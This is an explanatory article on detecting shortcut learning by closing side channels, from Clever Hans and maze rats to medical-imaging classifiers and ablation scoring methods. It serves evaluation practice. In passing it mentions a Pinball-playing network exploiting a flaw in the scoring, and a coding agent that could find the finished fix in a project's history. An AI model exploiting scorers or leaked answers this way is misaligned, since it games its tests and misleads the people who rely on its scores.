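# Testing whether a learned competence is real by closing its side channels

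## What the test is and where it comes from

Closing side channels is a way to test whether a person, animal or machine that does well on a task has the ability the task is meant to measure. Right answers can also come from a side channel, which is anything else in the situation that gives the answer away. The tester removes or alters one source of information at a time and records what happens to the score. Psychologists developed the main methods on animals, most famously a horse, more than a century ago. Researchers now test language models, image classifiers and software agents this way.

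### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching a Russian trotting horse named Hans. By 1904 Hans was answering questions by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and name musical notes, and he sometimes answered strangers correctly while von Osten was away. Von Osten showed him daily and took no money.

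In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to find out whether the horse's answers involved tricks. Pfungst (1911) reprinted their records in *Clever Hans*. One man watched the head of the horse's owner, von Osten, another watched his eyes, and others watched his hands. They saw no signal. Their report ruled out deliberate signs and any familiar kind of unintentional sign. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, but the commission had not tried to answer that question.

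The commission made one attempt to keep the answer from the questioner. The zoologist Schillings told Hans a number and left, and von Osten then came in and told Hans to do arithmetic with it. In five such trials Hans nearly always tapped the original number and ignored the arithmetic. Some onlookers knew that number, and Pfungst later suggested, without being sure, that Hans had been responding to one of them.

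Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf at the Psychological Institute in Berlin, ran the experiments that followed that autumn, most of them in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. The commission had watched for signals, whereas Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series, he showed Hans number cards. Hans got 98% of 42 trials right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 when nobody else could see the card. In another, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so only Hans heard both. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 on the same problems when the men knew the answer. The experimenters alternated the two conditions, so fatigue or a bad mood could not explain the failures.

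These trials showed that Hans needed someone present who knew the answer. To find out how the answer reached him, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and stood where the horse could hear him but not see him. Hans got 2 of 35 right. When the questioner stepped forward into view, Hans got 50 of 56 right. In 11 more trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so if they had merely upset him, he should also have failed with the questioner in view.

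An earlier attempt had nearly hidden this result. Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders, and Hans, who strained to see the questioner, could sometimes look past them. In 39 of 108 trials the observers could not tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which gave Hans an unsighted score of about 53% and would have made visual signs seem unnecessary.

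The sign was a movement of the questioner's head. The questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst and his colleagues tried to confirm the order with stopwatches. The jerk came before the horse's reaction in most trials with Schillings and with Pfungst himself, but the timings were mixed for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest.

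Pfungst removed the doubt by making the movements on purpose to control how many times the horse tapped. He reports this in his own book, although some later accounts say he never managed it. He told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst reports 26 tests of this kind with similar results. In these tests, the question and the questioner's posture called for different answers, and the horse followed the posture. Investigators later used this design to test facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand of a disabled person who is typing.

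### The terms

A *competence* is the ability that people take a score to show, together with the information that ability should use. Von Osten credited Hans with calculating from the spoken or written problem, but Hans was not getting his answers from the problem. A *channel* is any path by which information about the right answer can reach the system. The *intended channel* carries the information that the competence should use, which for Hans was the problem itself. Any other channel is a *side channel*, such as the questioner's head movements. A *shortcut* is a way of getting the answer that relies on a side channel and fails when that channel is gone.

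*Ablation* means removing or disabling one input, path or component to see what depended on it. The blinders, for example, removed the horse's view of the questioner. The tester then compares the remaining score with the *chance level*, the score expected from guessing without any information. On a test with four equally likely options, that is 25%. The chance level was harder to determine for Hans because he could tap any number and favored three. A sixth of the wrong answers he gave Pfungst were threes, so a correct three was very weak evidence. Pfungst attributed the few right answers in the trials without knowledge to luck. They never made up more than about one in ten overall.

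### The rats and the floor

Hans had one conspicuous side channel, the person standing beside him. Psychologists spent decades disagreeing about how rats found their way through mazes, even though a rat in a maze has no questioner.

*The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze* (Curtis, 1936) reviews conflicting experiments on which senses rats use to learn a maze. Watson blinded some rats, destroyed the sense of smell in others and partly deafened a third group, and all of them learned the maze about as well as normal rats. He concluded that rats steer mainly by kinaesthesis, the sense of one's own movements. Yet when he rotated the whole maze by 90 degrees, the rats lost their way, though the sequence of turns had not changed. Vincent found that rats readily used other senses when they could. With a scent of beef extract or cream cheese along the correct path, they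 made about 20 errors on average, compared with 67 for a control group. Lashley and Ball tested kinaesthesis directly by cutting pathways in the spinal cord, and most of their rats still ran a maze they had learned before the operation. But Dennis found that blind rats without whiskers could not even cross an open box to an exit without touching the sides.

Some of this conflict is to be expected when channels are redundant, because closing one changes nothing if another suffices. A cue that hardly anyone had considered caused some of it too.

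The physicist Richard Feynman (1974) made that cue famous in *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology. He told of a man named Young who built a long corridor with doors along both sides. Young wanted his rats to go to the third door along from wherever he put them in, but they went to the door where the food had been the time before. He repainted the doors so that they matched, used chemicals to change the smell, and covered the corridor so that the rats could not use the room to orient themselves. They could still tell which door it was. He finally found that they could tell by the sound of the floor as they ran, and he set the corridor in sand. Feynman called this the experiment that makes other rat experiments meaningful, and complained that later researchers had ignored it.

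Readers who looked for Young's paper never found it. The essay *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* traces the anecdote to the University of Michigan, where John Shepard studied floor cues for decades. It concludes that "Young" was probably Shepard's student Quin Curtis, who wrote theses on the subject in 1931 and 1936. A 1935 textbook describes Curtis covering a concrete floor with sand to a depth of 1.5 inches. His work closely matches Feynman's account in subject, method and date, though nobody has explained why the name is wrong. Shepard published almost nothing, which explains much of the neglect that Feynman blamed on the field.

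Shepard's maze consisted of units with identical layouts. The rat had to turn left at most junctions and right at one. His rats recognised the right-turn junction even when he started them from an unfamiliar point in the maze, so they could not have been counting turns. As Curtis recounts, Shepard raised the walls, ran the rats in darkness, shuffled the wall panels and wiped the floor with water, and none of this impaired their performance for long. Then he swapped the piece of flooring just before the right-turn junction with the matching piece one unit earlier. The rats became confused, and many turned right one unit too soon. Shepard believed they were hearing their footsteps resonate differently from place to place.

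The sand was meant to remove cues from the floor. In the 1931 experiments, Curtis spread oilcloth over the 1.5 inches of sand and trained rats on a run of three units. They then ran a three-unit pattern wherever he started them, and he concluded that the floor no longer gave them usable cues. His later thesis overturned that conclusion. In it, he started the rats two, three or four units from the exceptional junction in varying order, so a rat repeating a fixed pattern would be right on only about a third of its runs. On a similar floor, sand under rubber sheeting, the rats averaged 81%. Rats had probably been able to use such a floor all along, but in 1931 they had the easier method of repeating a fixed pattern.

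He went on to compare six floors by the share of runs that the rats completed without error at the end of training:

| Floor | Errorless runs |
|---|---|
| Smooth concrete | 87% |
| Sand under rubber sheeting | 81% |
| Bare sand, 1.5 inches | 67% |
| Bare sand, 3.5 inches | 65% |
| Bare sand, 9 inches | 53% |
| Suspended wire screen | 46% |

The comparison is rough, because different groups of rats ran on different floors and the concrete figure leaves out one rat that scored 29%. But eight rats ran on both the 3.5-inch and the 9-inch sand, and all eight did worse on the deeper sand. Curtis never found a floor on which the rats showed no learning at all. Feynman's version, in which the sand finally fools the rats, simplifies the thesis, where scores fell gradually as the sand muffled the channel.

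### Why training produces shortcuts

In a more recent case at Oxford, rats appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* quotes the case from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to introduce the same problem in machine learning, called "shortcut learning".

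A neural network learns by adjusting its internal weights so that its answers to the training examples move closer to the correct ones. The training signal depends only on those answers, not on which features the designers wanted the network to use. Any feature that predicts the correct answer will lower the error, and an easy feature will often do so before a difficult one becomes useful. Suppose that most of the photographs labelled "cow" show a cow in a pasture. A network that responds to grass will get most of them right, and while that works, training does little to make it learn the animal's shape. Test photographs from the same collection also show cows on grass, so the test score is high too. The network's reliance on grass becomes apparent only when it fails to recognize a cow somewhere else, such as on a beach.

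Hans was in much the same position. He got bread or carrots for correct answers, and Stumpf's explanation, in a report that Pfungst reprinted, was that years of such rewards had taught the horse to attend ever more closely to his master's posture. Von Osten thought he was rewarding arithmetic, but he was rewarding the right number of taps, which Hans could produce more easily by watching him than by calculating. This could happen without anyone cheating, even with a sincere teacher whose method looked sound.

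### Two directions

A tester can close a suspected side channel while leaving intact the problem and everything a real competence needs to solve it. If the competence is real, the score should survive. Hans's score fell from 89% to 6%. A fall like that shows that the score depended on the closed channel, provided that closing it did no other harm. The trials in which Hans wore the blinders but could still see the questioner were valuable because they checked for such harm. If the score holds up, the tester has ruled out only the channel that was closed. Shepard's rats ran well in the dark, between shuffled walls and over a washed floor, but they were still getting the answer from the floor.

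Testing in this direction also depends on guessing which side channel is in use. The 1904 commission included a circus manager who knew the usual tricks of animal training, but he missed a movement of the questioner's head. Stumpf, if he expected any involuntary signal, expected a faint whisper through the nose.

The tester can instead close the intended channel and leave everything else in place. A system that works from the problem should then score at chance, because it no longer has the problem. Pfungst did this too, by not asking Hans anything. Hans answered just as accurately when his questioner had not asked the question, even in thought. He tapped five times even if Pfungst settled on the number five only after the tapping had begun.

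This second procedure doesn't require the tester to list possible side channels in advance. If the answers are still right well above chance when no question is asked, information about them is arriving by some other path, even if the tester has no idea which. Finding that path takes further work, like Pfungst's with the blinders. The result also doesn't prove that the competence is missing. A pupil who can pick the right options on a reading test without seeing the passage may still read well, but her score on that test is no evidence that she does.

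## Stating the claim and listing the channels

Hans's method was a shortcut only because von Osten had claimed that the horse could calculate. If he had claimed that Hans could read a person's posture, the questioner's head movements would have been the intended channel, and the same trials would have supported that claim. A test therefore starts with a written claim that specifies the competence, the cases it covers and the information the system may use.

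For a medical classifier, the claim might be that the network detects pneumonia from the appearance of the lungs in frontal chest X-rays of adults, at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The type of X-ray, the patients and the hospitals determine which images belong in the test. The phrase "from the appearance of the lungs" is needed to define the side channels, because without it a network that relied on the make of the scanner could still satisfy the claim.

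*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes a similar view of benchmarks, the standard sets of test items researchers use to compare AI systems. It treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, not of the benchmark, so the same score can support a narrow claim but not a broad one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, asks authors to state how they intend the score to be interpreted, how they will run the test, and what decision the score will inform. Many authors don't clearly define even the competence they are testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or none.

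### The same cue under two claims

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation between an input feature and the target as *spurious* if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The survey's example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If the classifier is supposed to go by the bird's characteristics, the lake behind a duck is a spurious cue, but if it is supposed to go by habitat, the lake in the same photograph is relevant and the duck's webbed feet are spurious.

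Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others arise when people collect the data, for instance if a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. New pictures by other photographers will lack the signature, but most of the waterbirds in them will still be on water, so gathering new data closes only the signature channel.

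Researchers don't agree on what makes a cue illegitimate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers and found that very few used the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal. Researchers objected to a cue because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it could harm someone. These grounds can conflict. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a tube is a good sign of a collapsed lung at almost any hospital. A network that relies on the tube may do well on new data but could still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Claiming that the network detects a collapsed lung "from the appearance of the lungs" rules the tube out in advance.

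### Where to look

With the claim written down, the tester lists the possible side channels. There are six places to search:

- Inside the item, including its wording, length and position: the correct option in a multiple-choice test may tend to be the longest.
- Around the item, including file data and scanner marks: one hospital's X-rays may carry a distinctive label in the corner.
- In the history of earlier trials and actions: the rats in Feynman's story went to the door where the food had been the time before.
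- In the model: it may have memorised the test questions and their answers during training, which is one form of *contamination*.
- In the surroundings, including people, tools and networks: Hans had his questioner, and a coding agent may find the finished repair in a project's stored history.
- In the measurement, including the answer format and the scoring: a scorer that accepts any reply containing the right word will also accept a reply that lists every option.

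Testers can easily overlook the measurement as a side channel because they built it themselves. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that played Atari Pinball better than people do. The network moved the ball close to a scoring switch, then nudged the table to roll the ball back and forth over the switch indefinitely, without needing the flippers. A real machine would soon have registered a tilt. Formats can also affect comparisons between models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that some with a similar score format or task structure produced more similar model rankings than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

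### Finding channels nobody listed

An *attribution map* marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a network's answer. Lapuschkin's team made theirs by passing the output score back through the network, layer by layer, and dividing it among the pixels so that the shares added up to the score. They compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The maps for one, a deep neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The maps for the other, an older type of classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. To check that the tag mattered, the team cut it out, which greatly weakened the older classifier's horse score and barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to horse.

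The neural network had a side channel too. It accepted only square images, so software padded the edges, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes, and found it only when a program grouped the maps by similarity.

Maps also miss cues that have no particular location. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that a map can't locate an image's overall brightness, and that a map highlighting an object doesn't reveal which property of the object mattered. Their method tests words instead of pixels. A second model rates how well each picture matches each of about 20,000 common English words. For every word, they find the direction in the tested model's internal activations that best predicts those ratings,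 then measure how much a small step in that direction changes the answer.

Janizek and colleagues applied this to a model that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. "Tattoo" and "purpura", a kind of purple spot, were among the words that pushed it towards "malignant". The pictures that best matched them showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy. The researchers then added ink dots to pictures of plain skin, and the dots had the predicted effect. The dots mattered on darker skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on lighter skin only without them. A change of prompt can therefore open or close a side channel. The method failed on cues about position, such as left versus right, which maps handle well. It also requires access to the model's internals.

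A pretrained network can contain a side channel before anyone chooses a task for it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a network that had learned from a large collection of X-rays without diagnostic labels. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It correctly classified every image from one of the two data sources, but in the other it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. Attribution maps showed that PubMedCLIP rated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because both had text printed on them. Any other classifier built on the same network could inherit the problem.

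For text, testers can start by counting how often each word appears with each label. Suppose that most film reviews containing the word "popcorn" are positive. The screening step in *UNMASK* (2026) would check whether the classifier calls negative reviews positive more often when they contain the word. This works only if some negative reviews contain it, and it finds only cues that someone has thought to define. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does something comparable for images, using classifiers that each respond to a single cue. Sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public set of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three sets that medical professionals had curated.

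Counts in the data alone can't show which cues a model uses. Janizek and colleagues trained models on pictures in which a cue went with one label, then audited them on pictures in which it went with the other. An audit based only on correlations got the direction of the cue's effect right 18% of the time, compared with 92% for their method.

### Hospitals and scanners

Testing a model on data from another site doesn't require guessing which cue the model might be using. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network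 scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and about 1% of the NIH ones, so ranking the X-rays by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Institution can't help rank X-rays that all come from the same place, and on those the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. To test whether the network was relying on institution, Zech and colleagues put together groups of patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. The more strongly institution predicted pneumonia, the worse the network did on X-rays from elsewhere. When both institutions had a pneumonia rate of 5%, it scored 0.739 on their X-rays and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641.

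A network could identify the institution from the image more than 99.9% of the time for both institutions. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence, so covering the token would not have closed the channel. Staying within one hospital would not have closed it either. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department had different rates of pneumonia, and a network distinguished their portable X-rays without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

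In the first year of the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector and tested it on X-rays from Spain, where it lost half of its predictive performance. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, each image's score moved towards the opposite diagnosis by far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

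A detector's performance can drop at a new site for reasons other than side channels, such as a different standard for calling an X-ray positive. DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation by counting only the cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. Missing a side channel is a harder error to catch, because some side channels exist at every site. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a detector can use it and still perform well at the new site.

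### A channel nobody could locate

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On X-rays the networks reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, and they did nearly as well on images from other hospitals.

The researchers tested the likely explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or one type of equipment still predicted race. The evidence on disease is less clear than the rest, since a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75.

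They then degraded the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray, and the network still performed well. In most cases it did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. Noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80 and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72, and a filter that removed fine detail greatly reduced performance once it was strong enough. The network scored above chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. The signal was weaker in many of these tests, but the team could not tie it to any region, level of detail or known characteristic of the patients. Redundancy would produce this result, with many parts of the image each carrying enough of the information.

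The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart and transferred poorly between institutions. These predictions appeared to come from known differences between the patient groups.

Gichoya's team trained its networks to predict race, so their success shows that the information is available but not that a pneumonia detector uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for hospitals and scanners. In an experiment it describes, Zhang removed most of the hospital signal from the features of a network for tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. A tester who can't remove race from an image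 can still choose test cases in which race doesn't predict the diagnosis, and compare the error rates for each group.

### The list for a chest X-ray classifier

For the pneumonia network, whose claim allows only the appearance of the lungs, the list might look like this:

| Channel | Permitted? | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy areas in the lungs | Yes, the intended channel | Cover the lungs, which should bring the score down to chance |
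| Left-right marker | No | Cover it, or swap markers between images |
| Tubes and wires | No | Test on patients who have none |
| Scanner and image processing | No | Test on images from one scanner with the same processing |
| Hospital or department | No | Take the same share of pneumonia cases from each |
| Patient's position and direction of the beam | No | Test on a single view and crop every image alike |
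| Age and sex | Only if the claim adds them | Match patients with and without pneumonia |
| Other X-rays of the same patient in the training data | No | Keep all of a patient's X-rays on one side of the split |
| Different labelling standards between hospitals | No | Have the same radiologists relabel every test image |

The table has no rows for earlier trials or the surroundings, because this network receives one image at a time and has no tools. It includes labelling standards because at Mount Sinai the labelling program counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. That helped make the hospital a good predictor of the label.

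Testing on patients without tubes requires knowing which patients have one. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network for detecting collapsed lungs that scored 0.940 on X-rays with a chest tube and 0.770 on those without. In their own test of a newer model, the gap was only 0.028. But they relied partly on automatic labels to identify the tubes, and when they checked five of the images themselves, they found tubes in three that were labelled tube-free.

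A different claim would change the middle column. If Mount Sinai only wanted to decide which X-rays its radiologists should read first, it could permit the network to use the department and the scanner, since patients on the wards really do have pneumonia more often than those in the emergency department. It would then have to retest the network whenever it moved a scanner.

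## Choosing how to remove an input and how to score the loss

A tester who wants to cover the left-right marker on a chest X-ray has to put something in its place. A black square hides the marker, but black squares may not appear in the network's training data. If the score then falls, the cause could be the missing marker or the unfamiliar square. The meaning of the result therefore depends on the replacement and on how the tester combines the scores with and without the marker into one number.

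### Six ways to remove an input

| Method | Information that remains | How unusual the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Anything the gap gives away, such as its position | Ordinary for a model that accepts inputs of any length, impossible for one that needs a complete image |
| Blank it with black pixels or silence | The outline of the blank area, or the length of the silence | Often very unusual |
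| Replace it with an average | The outline again, and with a local average or blur, the broad shapes and colours | Less stark than black, but large flat patches are rare in photographs |
| Add noise | Part of the original, depending on the amount of noise | More unusual as the noise increases |
| Shuffle it between items | Whatever the items have in common | Each part is natural, though the combination may be odd |
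| Swap in a natural one from a chosen item | Whatever the replacement itself suggests | The same, but the tester can choose one that fits |

If a tester blacks out a bird along its edges, the silhouette may be enough to identify it, so covering it with a plain rectangle is safer.

Shuffling avoids blank areas. Suppose half of the patients in a test have pneumonia, and the tester shuffles the X-rays among all the patients. About half of them will get an X-ray from someone with the same diagnosis, so a network that reads X-rays perfectly will score about 50%, which is chance level. If the tester instead gives every patient an X-ray from someone with the opposite diagnosis, the same network will score zero. This no longer counts as removing the input, because each new X-ray points to the wrong answer.

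*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on short video clips in which a visible object makes the sound. The model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B correctly named what was visible in 77% of clips with the original soundtrack, 71% with silence, and 59% with the soundtrack of a different kind of clip. The model's measured reliance on sound is therefore 5 points using silence and 18 using a mismatched soundtrack. The larger figure includes the harm done by conflicting sound, such as a dog barking over a picture of a church bell.

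### Missing information or an unfamiliar input

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed that an unfamiliar input can badly mislead a tester about how much useful information remains in it. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.7% of intact test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage got 63.5% right. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, and the original network could not use it in that form.

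In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) looked at the wrong predictions such a network makes. As they blacked out more square patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed, because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original subject. They changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

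The researchers also tested a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a set, so they could delete patches without painting over them. The transformer usually kept its original answer even with large parts of the image missing, and when its answer changed, the new one tended to be related to the original. ResNet-50 also became much more stable when trained on photographs with half of the patches blacked out.

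This bias can make a test useless. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME, a popular attribution method, had ranked as most important to ResNet-50. The network's answers changed about as fast as when they removed patches at random, so the test could not distinguish a good ranking from a meaningless one.

A tester can check for this problem without retraining anything by making the same kind of change where it should not matter. Pfungst did this when he left the blinders on Hans and let the questioner step into view. For the X-ray network, the tester can put a black square identical to the one used on the marker over an empty corner. If that lowers the score as much as covering the marker does, the marker probably had little to do with the drop.

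Another check is to compare how often the model gives each answer before and after the removal. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures missingness bias by how far randomly removing features shifts the distribution of a model's predictions, and proposes a calibration to correct it. An excess of "crossword puzzle" predictions is an obvious warning, but a smaller shift towards one option of a multiple-choice test can also distort the score.

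Testers can also give the damaged items to people. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 273 multiple-choice questions that came with text, sound and either video or a picture. They damaged these inputs in 14 ways, for instance by dropping words, adding visual noise or muting part of the soundtrack. On questions whose original answer was still valid, the worst visual damage lowered the models' scores by 11.0 points on average but people's by only 2.2. The damaged pictures still contained enough for people to answer, so most of the models' loss came from difficulty with damaged pictures. This check works only for tasks that people do well, so it would not have helped Gichoya's team, whose networks recognised patients' race from X-rays, which radiologists could not do.

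### Testing the same model or training a new one

Removing an input at test time shows whether the trained model uses it, while retraining on the reduced input shows whether a model of the same kind can solve the task without it. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction, noting that retraining creates a series of new models and so reveals more about which features matter in the data set than about the original model.

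A small artificial data set in the paper by Hooker and colleagues shows how the two answers can differ. Each item consists of 16 numbers, which they generated with the formula

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The hidden number z is random, and the right answer is whether z is positive. The weights a are zero except in four places, so only four of the 16 numbers depend on z. The term dη spreads a shared random disturbance, η, across all 16, and is about ten times as strong as the contribution from z. The last term, ε/10, adds a little noise.

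Hooker and colleagues trained a linear model on all 16 numbers and then removed the 12 that contain no trace of z. The model's accuracy fell quickly. New models trained on the reduced data lost no accuracy until the researchers began removing the other four numbers. Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as an error because the 12 numbers reveal nothing about the answer. But the original model did depend on those 12, which are a good measure of the shared disturbance, because it could use them to subtract the disturbance from the four numbers that matter. The first result was therefore correct about the model, though it was misleading about the task, since a new model can learn to do the subtraction with those four alone.

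Suppose the pneumonia network loses 10 points when a tester covers the left-right marker with a black square, but loses nothing when the square is placed elsewhere. A new network, trained on images with the marker covered, matches the original score. This shows that the original network relied on the marker, although the task can be done without it. The new network may still rely on another side channel instead of the lungs, since Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most regions of an image.

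Researchers can also retrain a network with the intended channel removed instead of the side channel. If a network trained on X-rays with the lungs covered still detects pneumonia, the data set contains a shortcut. Finding out whether a network trained on complete X-rays uses that shortcut requires testing that network.

Hooker and colleagues developed a procedure for judging attribution maps called "remove and retrain", or ROAR. They removed the pixels that a map marked as most important in each image, trained new networks on the altered images and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing the pixels marked by a good map should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels, yet the basic methods they tested did no better than random. The remaining pixels can carry the same information as the removed ones and hide a loss, so the team repeated the test with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the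 pixels removed. Accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of that information is gone.

Later researchers found weaknesses in this remedy. If the tester removes whatever looks most like a bird, the hole has the shape of a bird, and a new network can learn to recognise that shape. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that found problems with using a fixed replacement value. One of those studies proposed a variant called Remove-and-Debias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent "blurriness bias" in both the original method and that variant, so a high score may partly reflect how blurry a map is.

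The choice often depends mainly on cost. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on every altered version of their data, which few testers could afford to do with a large language model. Outsiders also can't retrain a model from scratch if its developer gives them access only to its answers. Most tests of large language models therefore remove the input at test time, which makes the choice of replacement more important.

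### When the choice changes the result

Kang and colleagues compared damaged inputs with missing ones, using blank frames for missing pictures and silence for missing sound. They report that models scored on average 4.3 points higher with damaged text than with no text. But models scored 1.9 points lower with damaged pictures than with blank frames, and 2.7 points lower with damaged sound than with silence.

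These three results vary in strength. The text result holds for all 14 models, even under the most harmful text damage. The sound result mostly holds, since 12 of the models did worse with the most harmful kind of heavy sound damage than with complete silence. The picture result is doubtful because, in the paper's detailed scores, nine of the 14 models did better under even the most harmful kind of heavy visual damage than with blank frames.

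A model may also give a definite answer about a blank input instead of indicating that it can't tell. Chen and colleagues asked models about the picture when every frame was black, or about the sound when the clip was silent, and offered "None of the above" as an option. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it for 3% of the black clips and 1% of the silent ones. The other models that the researchers had not specially trained chose it in 0.6% to 56% of trials. Telling a model that an input is missing can change its answers too.

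The models could often infer the answer from the remaining channel, as when a dog in the picture suggests barking. Without the extra option, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the sound in 60% of clips when it had both picture and soundtrack, and in 96% when the researchers had silenced the soundtrack. The much higher score without sound is a reason to doubt that the 60% measures hearing.

Removing an input can also raise a score by making one answer more attractive. *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models pairs of product listings and asked which rule, if any, showed that the two products were different. Removing the pictures lowered average accuracy by 17.5 points, but removing the titles raised it by 8.2 points, and all ten models improved.

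Removing the titles raised accuracy on pairs where no rule applied and lowered it on pairs where one did. Sellers describe the same product in different words, and the models sometimes mistook a difference in wording for a difference between products. Without titles, they made that mistake less often but also missed real differences. On a test with fewer pairs where no rule applied, the same removal could have lowered overall accuracy. Testers can find such effects by reporting the change in accuracy separately for each right answer.

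### Three ways to score the loss

Let *F* be the *full score*, with every input present, *B* the *blind score*, with the intended channel removed, and *c* the chance level. For example, if a model scores 80% on a test with four options per question, and 50% without the picture the questions are about, then *F* = 80, *B* = 50 and *c* = 25.

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | F − B | 30 points |
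| Retained share | B / F | 0.63 |
| Chance-corrected share | (B − c) / (F − c) | 25 / 55 = 0.45 |

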